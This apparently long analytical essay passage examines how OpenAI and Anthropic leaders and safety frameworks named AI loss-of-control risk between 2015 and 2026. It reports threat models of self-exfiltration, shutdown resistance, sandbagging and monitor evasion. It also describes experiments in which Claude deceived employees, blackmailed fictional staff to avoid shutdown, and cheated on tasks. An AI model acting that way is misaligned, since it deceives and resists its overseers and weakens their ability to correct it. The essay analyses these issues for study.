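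In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has life-altering potential*, which the Vernon Reporter also carried, Gross (2025) explained loss of control as "the idea that AI overpowers humans". This is clearer than Altman's label because it names AI as the actor, and it fits his example. Gross also wrote that Altman thought it very unlikely, but Altman's answer to Blackwell only ranked it below misuse. Fortune (2025) kept the label and added "as sci-fi warns", which reminds readers where they have seen the idea but doesn't explain what would happen.

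The film also seems inconsistent with what Altman had said a few minutes earlier. Asked whether AI would develop its own morality, he replied that he was "very much in the tool camp" and that people too easily see a creature in AI. But tools don't normally resist being turned off. He may have meant only that a system can resist shutdown without being a creature, which would be consistent, but the scene he chose has a character with a voice and a will.

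### Why the term spread

The term is fairly new in this sense. Most of the 130 works that Stix and colleagues reviewed didn't use it, which they suspect is because it only recently became a name for this danger. The UK government was using it by September 2023, when it announced that its AI Safety Summit would focus on "misuse risks" and "loss of control risks". At the summit, on November 1, it held a roundtable called "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI" (UK government, 2023).

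One explanation is that the term is neutral enough for people who disagree about the cause to use. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, supports this. Its chapter on loss of control has two headings, one about humans handing over control to misaligned AI systems and the other about AI systems that "actively reduce human control". "AI takeover" would have suited the second much better than the first. The chair's statement from the UK government then reported that participants found loss of control "particularly pressing", which they could agree on without choosing between the two causes.

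The term has also entered law. In 2024 a California State Assembly committee analyzing an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, quoted a warning about "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". In June 2025 the governor's expert group listed "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control" among severe risks, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The EU code adopted the term in July, and SB 53 repeated the expert group's list in its findings in September, with small changes.

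Lawmakers have found "loss of control" convenient as a heading, but it has worked less well as a legal test. The EU's drafters had to add a definition, and California's used "evading the control" in the provision that sets a threshold of deaths and damage. Aviation and nuclear rules offered little help because, as Stix and colleagues found, the term's meaning varies even within a single industry. The researchers warn that without a common definition, officials may raise false alarms or miss a real warning.

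The other explanation is that the term spread because it is mild. The best dated evidence is the UK's announcement of September 2023. Its entry on misuse mentions a "bad actor", biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of life. Its entry on loss of control mentions no bad actor or victims, only possible risks from advanced AI that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions". A minister could use that wording in public without alarming anyone. But the announcement doesn't show why officials chose the term, and they may have known less about how loss of control would cause harm.

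If companies had promoted the term to calm the public, it should have appeared first in their documents. The company safety frameworks that Chin and colleagues cite for the idea date from 2024 to 2026, after the summit. This is only weak evidence that companies didn't promote the term for that purpose, because the researchers cite recent versions of the frameworks and companies could have used the phrase earlier in private talks with governments.

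Altman's use of "loss of control" does not meet the test for a euphemism either. He had a plainer phrase available, since he used "take over the world" in the same answer, though for a different danger. He also followed the mild term immediately with a description of a machine that refuses to be turned off.

The term doesn't sound mild to everyone, either. It appears beside "extinction" in the international report, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* complains that people in AI policy often see it as "closer to science fiction scenarios". Those people already take the phrase to be about AI, but they dismiss it because they picture the AI in films.

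## OpenAI's wording, 2015 to 2026

A critic can make a company seem to have softened its language by quoting one frightening sentence from an early year and one calm sentence from a recent one, and its defenders can do the reverse. Four rules make such selective quotation harder. The statements should come from the same speaker, or at least from people in the same job. They should be the same kind of text, since an executive joking at a public event doesn't use the language of a safety policy. They should be complete, because journalists tend to excerpt the most alarming part. Any counts should be rates, usually per 10,000 words.

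A rate is the number of uses per 10,000 words. Three uses of "rogue" give a rate of 15 in a post of 2,000 words and 1.5 in a report of 20,000 words, so a reader of the post meets the word ten times as often.

Rates are unreliable for very short texts. OpenAI (2026) announced a new governance document that May in about 160 words, using "loss of control" once, in a list of topics. That gives a rate of about 60 per 10,000 words, although the announcement is not alarming. A person should also check what a computer counts. The same announcement said that OpenAI's practices "align with emerging legal requirements", and a search for "align" would count this remark about legal compliance as one about the aims of AI systems.

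Sam Altman's wording is useful for this comparison because he has written about the danger under his own name since 2015. When he published his first essay on the subject, he ran Y Combinator, a company that invests in startups, and OpenAI didn't exist yet. The essay is evidence of what he was willing to write then, which may differ from what he would write as OpenAI's chief executive.

### "Wipes us out"

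In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), Altman described the "development of superhuman machine intelligence" as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Senator Blumenthal read that sentence, the essay's best known, back to him eight years later. The threat in it is development, which is something people do, but Altman soon made the machine the subject. He wrote that it would not have to be evil "to kill us all". He thought it more likely that the machine doesn't care much about people either way but "wipes us out" while pursuing some other goal. He pointed out that people wash their hands without wishing the bacteria any harm.

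He also explained where such a goal could come from. Developers give a program something to optimize, and he had learned as a student that programs often do this in ways nobody predicted. Someone might tell a program to survive and reproduce. Even if nobody did, survival would probably help it achieve many other goals. The post clearly describes misaligned AI without using the word "alignment". Under the five steps, the AI acts, the cause is its own aims, and the harm is the death of everyone. He hedged about how likely this is and when it might happen.

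Four times in the post, Altman used a verb that has the machine destroying people or other living things. It could "destroy every human in the universe", kill everyone, or wipe everyone out, and in a speculation about why nobody has heard from aliens, it wipes out biological life. The post has about 1,100 words, so the rate is roughly 36 per 10,000. The count excludes "killer robots", which Altman mentioned only as something machines were still far from being able to build without help.

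Some of the post's wording names no actor. Altman wrote that progress might suddenly speed up and "things could get out of control very quickly". He also wrote that if humans stop being the fittest species, "we may go away". That last phrase meets all three conditions for a euphemism, because he had a plainer phrase, had used it for the same outcome a few paragraphs earlier, and chose a much milder one here. Readers who had just read "kill us all" would not have been misled, but a critic who quoted only "we may go away" could make Altman seem unconcerned about human extinction in 2015.

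His other famous remark from that year was closer to a joke. He said AI "will probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but in the meantime there would be great companies. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* objects that people usually share the first half without the second, and argues that Altman was acknowledging a tension, not making a forecast. The objection is fair, but the second half doesn't take back the first, because "in the meantime" is funny only if the end of the world is still coming. The article's headline also omits "most likely, sort of", which is much of the joke.

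AI is the subject of Altman's joke, but "lead to" gives little indication of what the AI does. Cheap credit can lead to a banking crisis without having goals. Altman described the mechanism in writing that year, but someone who heard only the joke would have had to guess it. Comparing the joke with one of OpenAI's 2026 policy documents would exaggerate any change in wording, because they are different kinds of text.

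### From "grievous harm" to "a small misalignment"

Altman's warning about a misaligned system was less definite in his February 2023 blog post, where he wrote of "grievous harm to the world" instead of the death of every human. He also named an autocratic regime as a second possible cause of such harm, which he had not discussed in the first 2015 post.

In May he published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* with his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that the systems they were worried about would have "power beyond any technology yet created". That phrase describes an ability, so a reader could fear either the machine or its owner. They also argued that people around the world "should democratically decide on the bounds and defaults" for AI systems. This made people the subject of an important sentence about control more than three years before OpenAI put them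 in a title.

Within about five months in 2023, Altman said "lights out for all of us", wrote about a misaligned system, told the Senate that the technology could "go quite wrong", and signed a statement about extinction. Whether the following years look calmer or more alarmed can depend on which of these statements someone picks to represent his wording in 2023.

In June 2025, Altman used "misalignment" for a much smaller problem. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT, so "a small misalignment" multiplied across all of them could cause "a great deal of negative impact". The scale of the harm here comes from the product's popularity, whereas in 2015 it came from the machine's power. "Negative impact" could mean almost anything, including bad advice given very often.

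The essay's only example of misaligned AI is social media feeds. Altman wrote that their algorithms are good at keeping people scrolling, but that they do it by "exploiting something in your brain" that overrides what people want in the long term. Altman makes the algorithms the actor in this sentence. Whether they are misaligned depends on whose intentions count. The algorithms go against what users would want on reflection, but the companies that run the feeds presumably wanted people to keep scrolling.

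The example is useful because it is familiar and doesn't require a villain. Altman also took the problem seriously enough to make "solve the alignment problem" the first step of his plan, ahead of making superintelligence cheap and widely available. But a reader who learned the term from this essay would associate misaligned AI with wasted time rather than extinction, the danger raised in the 2015 post, which didn't use the term.

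Six weeks after the essay, at a Federal Reserve conference, Altman acted out an AI that refuses to let anyone turn it off, which suggests he still believed in the larger danger. The difference probably reflects the occasion. He wrote the essay to persuade people that rapid change would feel manageable, while at the conference he was answering a question about what kept him up at night.

OpenAI's corporate posts could also be graver than his essay. *AI progress and recommendations* described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and added that "obviously" nobody should deploy one without being able to "robustly align and control" it. That wording would put the fault on a developer who went ahead anyway, and it doesn't describe what the system would then do.

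### The names in OpenAI's safety framework

Versions of a safety framework are better suited to comparison than speeches and essays, because they share an author and a purpose. OpenAI's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and how it must respond when a model has them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated December 18, 2023, had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and "model autonomy". The last covered AI escaping control. "Autonomy" is a property of a model rather than a harm, and it can be useful, since customers want an agent that works without constant supervision.

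OpenAI's explanation of the model autonomy category began with misuse by people. It said that model autonomy "enables actors to run scaled misuse" that can adapt and evade attempts to shut it down. In the next sentence, OpenAI added that a model also needs autonomy to improve itself, acquire resources or exfiltrate itself, which means copying itself out of the company's computers.

OpenAI described the highest risk level, "critical", far more directly, but only in the last row of a table. A model would reach this level if it could survive and replicate "in the wild" with minimal human instruction, escape existing security, or do AI research entirely on its own. OpenAI said that in the first two cases "controlling the model would be very difficult" and the model might adapt to people's attempts to shut it down.

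*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post about the successor to the 2023 framework, says the earlier version contained only "one extremely frustrating sentence on alignment". OpenAI may have left most of the subject out because another team was responsible for it. The 2023 framework describes itself as one piece of the company's approach to safety, and it lists Superalignment, the team working on how to align systems much smarter than people, as a separate group. The public document would still have given outsiders a lopsided idea of what worried the company.

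In April 2025 OpenAI split "model autonomy" into three categories. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made "AI Self-improvement" a tracked category, which has thresholds and requires OpenAI to have safeguards ready when a model crosses one. "Long-range Autonomy" and "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" became research categories, which OpenAI studies but doesn't yet consider well enough understood to track. The framework also added the research categories "Undermining Safeguards" and "Sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

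These names describe what the AI would do, and the definitions add specific behaviors. Autonomous replication includes the ability to "resist shutdown" and commit crimes, either on instruction or "at its own initiative". OpenAI also distinguished two possible sources of severe harm: a malicious user who uses the model to cause it, and "a misaligned model, which autonomously causes the harm".

However, the risks with the plainest names came with the weakest requirements. If a model reached the critical threshold for self-improvement, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI set no such threshold for a model that could replicate and resist shutdown, saying that its understanding of these risks was "not yet sufficiently mature". The LessWrong post praised the new attention to misalignment but pointed out that only the cybersecurity category triggered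 safeguards against it. The framework's main table confirms this, although a separate entry calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy reaches a high level in any tracked category.

Self-improvement was the only one of the three categories that OpenAI tracked, and OpenAI described it more mildly than the other two, writing that it "could also create new challenges for human control of AI systems". Fortune (2025) put the same worry more strongly, as the possibility that models "will self-improve and escape human control". OpenAI's wording is close to a euphemism, but not quite one. In 2023 OpenAI had written more plainly that "controlling the model would be very difficult", but that was about a model that had copied itself, whereas the newer phrase is about research moving too fast for people to keep up with.

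OpenAI first used "loss of control" as a category name in May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its own decisions. The definition of "loss of control" combines the EU code's wording, about what people can no longer do, with California's, about a model evading control. This suggests that OpenAI took the category name from regulators. It is also some further evidence against the theory that companies spread the term to calm the public, because OpenAI had published two versions of the Preparedness Framework without making "loss of control" a category.

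OpenAI combined the wording of two laws in its definition of loss of control, which made the grammar awkward. In one place it defines loss of control as risks that come from an inability, "including evading the controls" of a developer, but doesn't say who does the evading. A few pages later, it specifies that humans lose the ability and the model does the evading. There OpenAI also writes that loss of control "could result in" a model evading its developer's controls, although one would expect the evasion to come first.

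The document sets out three tiers. A model in the lowest tier deceives only in narrow situations when strongly prompted. In the middle tier, it can reliably evade detection, including by people who monitor its written reasoning. In the highest tier, monitoring can no longer rule out "evasion of human control", and the model can acquire resources while others are trying to stop it. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

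On August 18, a month after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the rules no longer fitted its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It also made it compulsory to monitor training runs for its most capable models, which takes about 20 percent more computing. Constantin wrote of a model that "escaped" and "broke into" Hugging Face. OpenAI's own post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, referred to "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" and to "growing risks associated with" capable systems.

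After the rewrite, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still used the existing framework and its categories to judge that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. It said Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws "without a person guiding each step". The phrase describes a model that works independently but doesn't suggest that it disobeys people.

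Other documents from that fall use the word "misalignment" in their titles and headings. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, came with six reports about things its models had done over the previous six months. The post also calls these "unexpected or concerning model behavior", a fairly soft description on its own, but the same sentence includes "model misalignment". In November, OpenAI promised protection against "misuse and misalignment at scale" in a heading of *Managing frontier AI risk*, explicitly naming two dangers that readers had previously had to distinguish for themselves.

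### People as the subject

In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) warned instead that the main danger was that "a small handful of companies" might hold power by using and controlling superintelligence. The alternative was for people to hold that power "in a decentralized way". In the scenario he feared, the AI remains under control, but too few people control it.

The essay is almost exactly as long as the 2015 post, about 1,100 words, so the counts are easy to compare. The 2015 post describes machines destroying, killing or wiping out living things four times, and the April 2026 essay never does. Uses of "alignment" rose from none to two, or about 18 per 10,000 words. Both are about work still to do. The essay says OpenAI must "continue to do great work on technical alignment" and may at times have to solve serious alignment problems before going further, but it doesn't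 explain what might happen if that work failed.

These numbers are less decisive than they look. In such short texts, a single extra use changes the rate by 9 per 10,000. Two of the four uses from 2015 are in the same paragraph, so they are hardly independent evidence. More importantly, Altman wrote the 2015 post to explain why people should be afraid, under a heading in capitals to that effect. *Our principles* is a mission statement with sections on prosperity and democratization, and companies don't usually mention killing in mission statements. The counts show that the two texts treat the danger very differently, but not whether the difference comes from a change of mind or a change of job or purpose.

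TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course-correct* found that something had "definitely changed" since OpenAI's earlier statements. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* cited Altman's 2015 essay to challenge a later blog post in which he argued for working within the democratic process, even if it was messy and slow. If AI might really be the greatest threat to humanity's existence, Platformer asked, shouldn't people be expected to "freak out" at some point? Platformer's quotation leaves out the word "probably" from Altman's claim about the threat.

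The contrast between people and powerful companies remained in August. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* took its title from a podcast interview in which Altman worried that too few companies were steering AI. TechRadar reported that many took this as a reference to Dario Amodei. Altman also said he was concerned that AI might act autonomously and possibly escape human control. The phrase about people controlling the future now covered two dangers with different remedies. Spreading AI widely would weaken a few dominant companies, but it wouldn't obviously help against a system that nobody could control.

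In September, after Amodei's call for a slower pace, Altman agreed that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". His words don't describe a harm or who would cause it. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among the company's goals. "Remain" implies that people are still in the loop and could drop out of it.

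By November, Altman was repeating the idea in almost the same words. Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* (2026) presented his remark as a warning against surrendering decisions to advanced systems. Two weeks later, he told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He and Brockman agreed that handing it over would be a "terrible idea", but differed about the risks and safeguards. In this wording, control passes to AI or somebody hands it over, so AI need not take it.

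OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed on November 30, states a duty in its title without naming the danger. Altman's April essay had warned about a few companies. The November post opens by calling for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", though it later praises competition for helping to prevent a concentration of power.

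*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the post, in which Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather give up on superintelligence than develop it in a form that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future". They also argued that people might be unable to control even "perfectly aligned AI" if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

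The usual causes don't apply here, because the sentence assumes the AI's aims are good and nobody is misusing it. The cause is the gap in ability, together with the decision to create it, made by the same builders who would surrender control. The wording is gentler than in 2015 because nobody dies, but the claim is more worrying in one respect. The 2015 post described a machine that didn't care about people, which leaves room to hope that a caring machine would be safe. According to the new post, a caring machine might not be safe either.

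Altman and Brockman were also more specific about what to do, proposing that companies agree on limits, show that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold, and measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Faisal pointed out that the post gave no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement and didn't mention governments. In 2015 Altman had given his second post the heading "The need for regulation", as the reprint in *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* shows. OpenAI's September post on standards had called for national and international ones, so the omission doesn't mean he had given up on governments.

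Others outside OpenAI also emphasized human control. On the day the post appeared, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. Altman and Brockman may have picked up a phrase already popular with governments, or they may have wanted to join the same discussion.

### A dip in the essays and a clearer framework

The table lists the main statements in order. Its counts include only verbs that describe an AI destroying or killing living things, and only those in the two complete essays of equal length.

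| Date | Term or phrase | Who acts | Cause | Count (rate per 10,000 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, Altman's essay | "wipes us out" | The machine | AI's own aims | 4 (about 36) |
| 2015, Altman's joke | "lead to the end of the world" | AI, loosely | Unstated | |
| February 2023, Altman's post | "misaligned superintelligent AGI" | The AI, or an autocratic regime | AI's own aims, or misuse | |
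| December 2023, safety framework | "model autonomy" | People first, then the model | Misuse first | |
| April 2025, safety framework | "a misaligned model" | The model | AI's own aims, with misuse listed separately | |
| June 2025, Altman's essay | "a small misalignment" | Feed algorithms, in the example | AI's own aims | |
| April 2026, Altman's essay | "a small handful of companies" | Companies | Human choices | 0 (0) |
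| May 2026, legal framework | "loss of control" | Humans lose it, the model evades | Misalignment, deception or self-improvement | |
| September 2026, Altman | "slower than it otherwise could be" | Nobody | Unstated | |
| November 2026, Altman and Brockman | "surrenders humanity's control" | The builders | Too large a gap in ability | |

Altman's essays became less alarming after 2015, then partly returned to their earlier warnings. In 2015 he wrote that AI could kill everyone. By 2025 his example of misalignment was a social media feed, and in April 2026 he presented other companies as the main danger. That fall he focused again on humanity losing control, though the AI in the November post doesn't attack or deceive anyone. OpenAI's statements as a whole show no steady change.

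The dip is weak evidence that Altman's beliefs changed, since he described a machine that refuses to be turned off in July 2025, in the middle of it. The attack on Hugging Face is an obvious possible explanation for the return, because it gave OpenAI a real event to respond to and made silence about control harder to defend. Altman had expressed the worry before the attack, so the attack can't have been the source of the idea, but it may well have affected how prominently he wrote about it.

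The change in the safety framework is better supported, because the 2023 and 2025 versions are the same kind of document from the same company. The 2023 version introduced the danger as something that would help people misuse a model. The 2025 version described a misaligned model causing the harm by itself, and by late 2026 OpenAI had a separate procedure for reporting misalignment. OpenAI's technical documents were therefore becoming more explicit about what an AI might do while Altman's essays were becoming less so.

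## Anthropic's wording, 2021 to 2026

Dario Amodei's words for AI that escapes human control have been less consistent than the approach to risk he claims for Anthropic, and they changed more than once in 2026 alone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company aims to stay consistent as the politics of AI change, a consistency that Altman's essays don't show. He wrote that Anthropic cautiously argued for an evidence-based approach to the risks when talking about them was popular, and continued to do so after the subject became unpopular. This may be an accurate account of the company's approach.

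### The early texts

In 2023, two years after it was founded, Anthropic published a statement of its views on AI safety. It described several scenarios, including a pessimistic one in which people "cannot control or dictate values to" a system that is broadly more capable than they are. In that case, Anthropic wrote, its role would be to provide evidence that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe and to "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from developing dangerous AIs.

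People are the subject of the sentence about control, and they can fail without the AI doing anything. The cause is the gap in ability, as in the post that OpenAI's leaders published in November 2026. But Anthropic was describing one of several possible worlds, so it would be wrong to quote the sentence as the company's forecast.

Amodei testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023, and in his September 2026 essay he linked to the written testimony as an example of the "well-considered regulation" that Anthropic had supported. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he recalled that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day be able to produce biological weapons, or engage in "autonomous misbehavior" that could threaten humanity in extreme cases. This recollection is decent evidence of what worried him then, but weaker evidence of the words he used,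 because people tend to describe old worries in their current vocabulary.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, ties a model's protections to numbered AI Safety Levels. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3. The company's measurements had suggested that AI models might be giving real help to people trying to make biological weapons, perhaps doubling or tripling their chance of success.

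"AI Safety Level 3" mentions neither the weapons nor the people who might use them. A reader could take a higher level to mean a safer model, when it means the model needs stronger protections. A headline that gave only the level would tell the public very little. The name still isn't a euphemism by the test used here, because it labels a set of precautions and Anthropic openly explained the reason for them.

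Amodei has acknowledged the framework's faults. He wrote in January that Anthropic had repeatedly drawn lines that seemed important beforehand, only for them to "turn out to be silly in retrospect". In June he added that a rigid list of requirements could easily put 95 percent of the work into things that hardly matter while leaving out some of the biggest risks. A company may therefore rename or drop a category because it has learned something about the danger, and readers can't tell from the new name alone whether it also wanted to sound calmer.

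### A country of geniuses

Amodei's best-known phrase about AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the good that AI could do. He used it to sum up what he calls powerful AI, a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use a computer as a remote worker would. It can spend weeks on one task and run as millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

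In January 2026 he used the same country to explain the risks. He asked readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state and having to assess this country, which had appeared around 2027 with perhaps 50 million inhabitants. It could take ten cognitive actions for every one the adviser's own country could take. He then listed five things the adviser should worry about, and the country has a different role in each.

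| Danger | What the country is like | Who causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risks | It has intentions of its own and may be hostile | The country |
| Misuse for destruction | It follows instructions, like a country of mercenaries | Terrorists and others who make use of it |
| Misuse for seizing power | A powerful actor built it and controls it | A dictator or a company, for example |
| Economic disruption | It takes part peacefully in the world economy | Nobody on purpose |
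| Indirect effects | Its technology changes the world very quickly | Nobody on purpose |

Few executives separate the dangers this carefully. A senator in 2023 could have used this list to tell whether a witness was talking about jobs or the end of humanity.

However, comparing AI to a country suggests that millions of copies would act together, much as the word "species" does, because a country usually has one government. Amodei partly guarded against this by writing that the geniuses might have a wide range of motives, from complete obedience to something "strange and alien". The phrase also omits who owns the AI. He asked readers to suppose that the country were to "materialize somewhere in the world", but companies build datacenters, and his own company is one of the most likely to train the geniuses. In the same essay he wrote that humanity "is about to be handed" almost unimaginable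 power, wording that omits who would provide it.

Later in the essay, he did include AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to seize power, and he admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one.

### "Autonomy risks"

Amodei's label, like OpenAI's "model autonomy", uses the name of a useful property. His definition of powerful AI includes carrying out long tasks "autonomously, in the way a smart employee would". A reader who applies the five steps to the label alone will find no actor, cause or harm in it.

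The text under the label is very different. Amodei asked what the country's "intentions and goals" were and whether it was hostile. He wrote that it would clearly have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if "for some reason it chose to do so". The verb "chose" presents the AI as deciding as well as acting. He expressed little doubt that such a country could take over, and the "if" applied to whether it would want to, though a listener who remembers only that he hedged might think he doubted both.

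The section's second title, "I'm sorry, Dave", is the first half of the line from *2001: A Space Odyssey* that Altman had quoted from six months earlier. In the film, the astronaut Dave Bowman is outside his ship and orders HAL to open the doors, but HAL refuses because it has found out that the crew plans to disconnect it. Readers who don't know the film will see only an apology, but those who do will get from it most of what "autonomy risks" leaves out, including a machine with a motive and a man whose life depends on it.

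Amodei based his argument on how AI models are produced, not on the film. He called the process closer to "growing" something than building it, eight months before OpenAI's chief scientist used a similar phrase. He argued that many things can go wrong in that process and that some of the resulting behavior will be persistent and destructive. A model might read so much fiction about machines that rebel that it comes to expect the same of itself. It might conclude that people deserve extermination because they eat animals, or that it is in a video game it can win only by defeating everyone else. It might develop a personality that would count as paranoid or violent in a person.

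He acknowledged that these examples sound far-fetched, so he followed them with experiments on Anthropic's own models. Researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude deceived and undermined the company's employees. When they told Claude it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Models from other companies often did the same.

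In another experiment, Anthropic trained Claude on tasks where it could cheat but told it not to. Claude cheated and then, in Amodei's account, "decided it must be a 'bad person'" and began to behave badly in other ways. The company solved this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help researchers understand the tasks. Claude could then cheat without concluding that it was bad or misbehaving in other ways.

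In these passages, Claude is usually the subject of an active verb when it does something wrong, while Anthropic's actions are mostly in the passive, as in Claude "was given" the data, "was told" about the shutdown and "was trained" on the tasks. The context makes Anthropic's role clear, but a journalist who quoted only the active verbs would portray a malicious machine and leave out the experimenters. "Decided" also claims more than an experiment on behavior can easily show, and Amodei put the idea in quotation marks when he returned to the case shortly afterwards.

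"Autonomy risks" comes close to being a euphemism, because it is much milder than the words Amodei used for the same danger at the start of his next section. There he asked readers to assume they no longer had to worry that the country of geniuses "will go rogue and overpower humanity". But the label also has to cover cases as small as a model that cheats on a test, for which "overpower humanity" would be absurd, and the essay always uses plain words close to the mild ones. On its own, in a slide or a news summary, the label would meet all the conditions for a euphemism.

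### "Doomerism"

Before describing the risks of AI, Amodei asked people who discuss them to avoid "doomerism". He defined this as believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, as thinking about the risks "in a quasi-religious way".

His reasons were mainly practical. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, often through social media. They used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and called for extreme measures without evidence to justify them. In his view, this made a backlash inevitable, and the subject became so polarized that governments could do little about it. He wrote that by 2026 politicians were thinking about AI's opportunities, although the real danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

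This history is plausible, but Amodei offered no evidence that the language caused the backlash. Later in the essay he gave another reason governments had done so little. AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, he wrote, and with that much money at stake even the simplest safety measures were hard to adopt. If so, governments might have resisted regulation whatever language its supporters had used.

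Amodei also objected to the doomers' reasoning. The usual argument that AI will inevitably seek power is that developers train models on many different tasks and power helps with nearly all of them, so a model may learn to seek it everywhere, including in the real world and at people's expense. Amodei called this a vague conceptual argument that people mistake for proof. In his view, it relies on a model pursuing one narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found that models pick up a range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from. He accepted a more modest version, in which intelligence, coherent action and poor control are together "a recipe for existential danger".

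Critics objected to the word itself. One, who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 40 percent, complained that Amodei had conflated the idea that the risk is very high with the fact that some unreasonable people believe it. Amodei presumably would not want to be grouped with every careless person who thinks the risk is low.

The complaint is fair about how people will hear the word "doomer", though less fair about what Amodei wrote. By his definition this critic isn't a doomer, since 40 percent is a long way from inevitable. It also falls short of the claim Amodei said he rejected, that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". But most readers won't keep his definition in mind throughout an essay of about 21,000 words. They will remember that the head of Anthropic disapproves of doomers, and in ordinary speech a doomer is anyone who thinks AI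 may well kill everybody.

The same critic thought that people who skimmed the essay might not realize that "autonomy risks" could include the death of most or all of humanity. The headings and the short list of dangers near the start do not make this clear. The worst outcome in the list's entry on autonomy is that the country dominates the world, but forms of the word "exterminate" appear three times in the argument that follows.

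Amodei's advice about science fiction seems inconsistent with his own practice. He opened the essay with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". He named the chapter about jobs "Player piano", after Kurt Vonnegut's novel about automation, and took the title of the one about unforeseen effects from a horror story by H. P. Lovecraft. His ending was as close to a sermon as anything he criticized, saying that humanity's survival would depend partly on "our spirit and our soul".

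He could reply that he objected to lurid language used in place of evidence, and that he supplied plenty of evidence. That would answer most of the charge, but it wouldn't explain why an allusion to a murderous computer is suitable for a chapter title when other people's science fiction puts readers off. Most likely, he found such images effective. He wrote that he wanted to "jolt people awake", and the term "autonomy risks" was unlikely to do that on its own.

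In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a generally favorable review, Mowshowitz judged Amodei's essay entirely consistent with his earlier statements. So the January wording probably doesn't mark a change of mind, and the more interesting changes came afterwards.

### From "autonomy risks" to "losing control"

In his June essay on policy, Amodei mainly compared AI to airplanes. He proposed that the US government regulate the most capable models as it regulates aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to block a release. He described cars, airplanes and drugs as technologies that can kill many people "if designed or operated poorly".

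In January, Amodei had described AI as a country that might choose to conquer the world. His airplane comparison five months later makes AI sound much more passive, because an airplane makes no choices, and when one crashes, investigators look for a fault in the machine or a mistake by the people responsible for it. The comparison suits a proposal for inspections, which are a normal way to regulate machines but not to deal with a hostile power. His remark that AI models had become "tools of global and national strategic consequence" also makes AI sound passive. He warned that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, which implies a greater danger but still doesn't attribute any aims to the AI.

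He still wrote of "autonomy risks", but his proposal also used the regulators' term. It would require independent testers to check models for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, "loss of control of AI systems", and automated research that could speed up the other three. Later in the essay he called these "biological, cybersecurity, and autonomy risks", so he evidently used "autonomy risks" and "loss of control" to mean the same thing, although "autonomy" describes the AI and "loss of control" describes what happens to people.

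The two essays are long enough for rates of use to be meaningful. The table's counts include headings and notes, and the figures in brackets are approximate uses per 10,000 words.

| Expression | January 2026, about 21,000 words | June 2026, about 5,600 words |
|---|---|---|
| "autonomy risk" or "autonomy risks" | 12 (6) | 3 (5) |
| "misaligned" or "misalignment" | 11 (5) | 0 |
| "rogue" | 4 (2) | 0 |
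| "loss of control" | 0 | 1 (2) |

Amodei used "autonomy risks" at nearly the same rate in both essays, although the count fell by three quarters because the June essay is shorter. The absence of "misaligned" and "misalignment" from the June essay is more striking, though the January essay has a long chapter on how models go wrong, while the June essay covers taxes, drug approval and civil liberties as well as safety. His single use of "loss of control" shows only that he had started using the term.

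Only one of the four uses of "rogue" in January describes powerful AI, a distinction that a word search would not show. Two describe people or companies, as in "rogue actors" who want to cause destruction. The other is in Amodei's remark that nobody expects a robot vacuum cleaner or a model airplane to go rogue.

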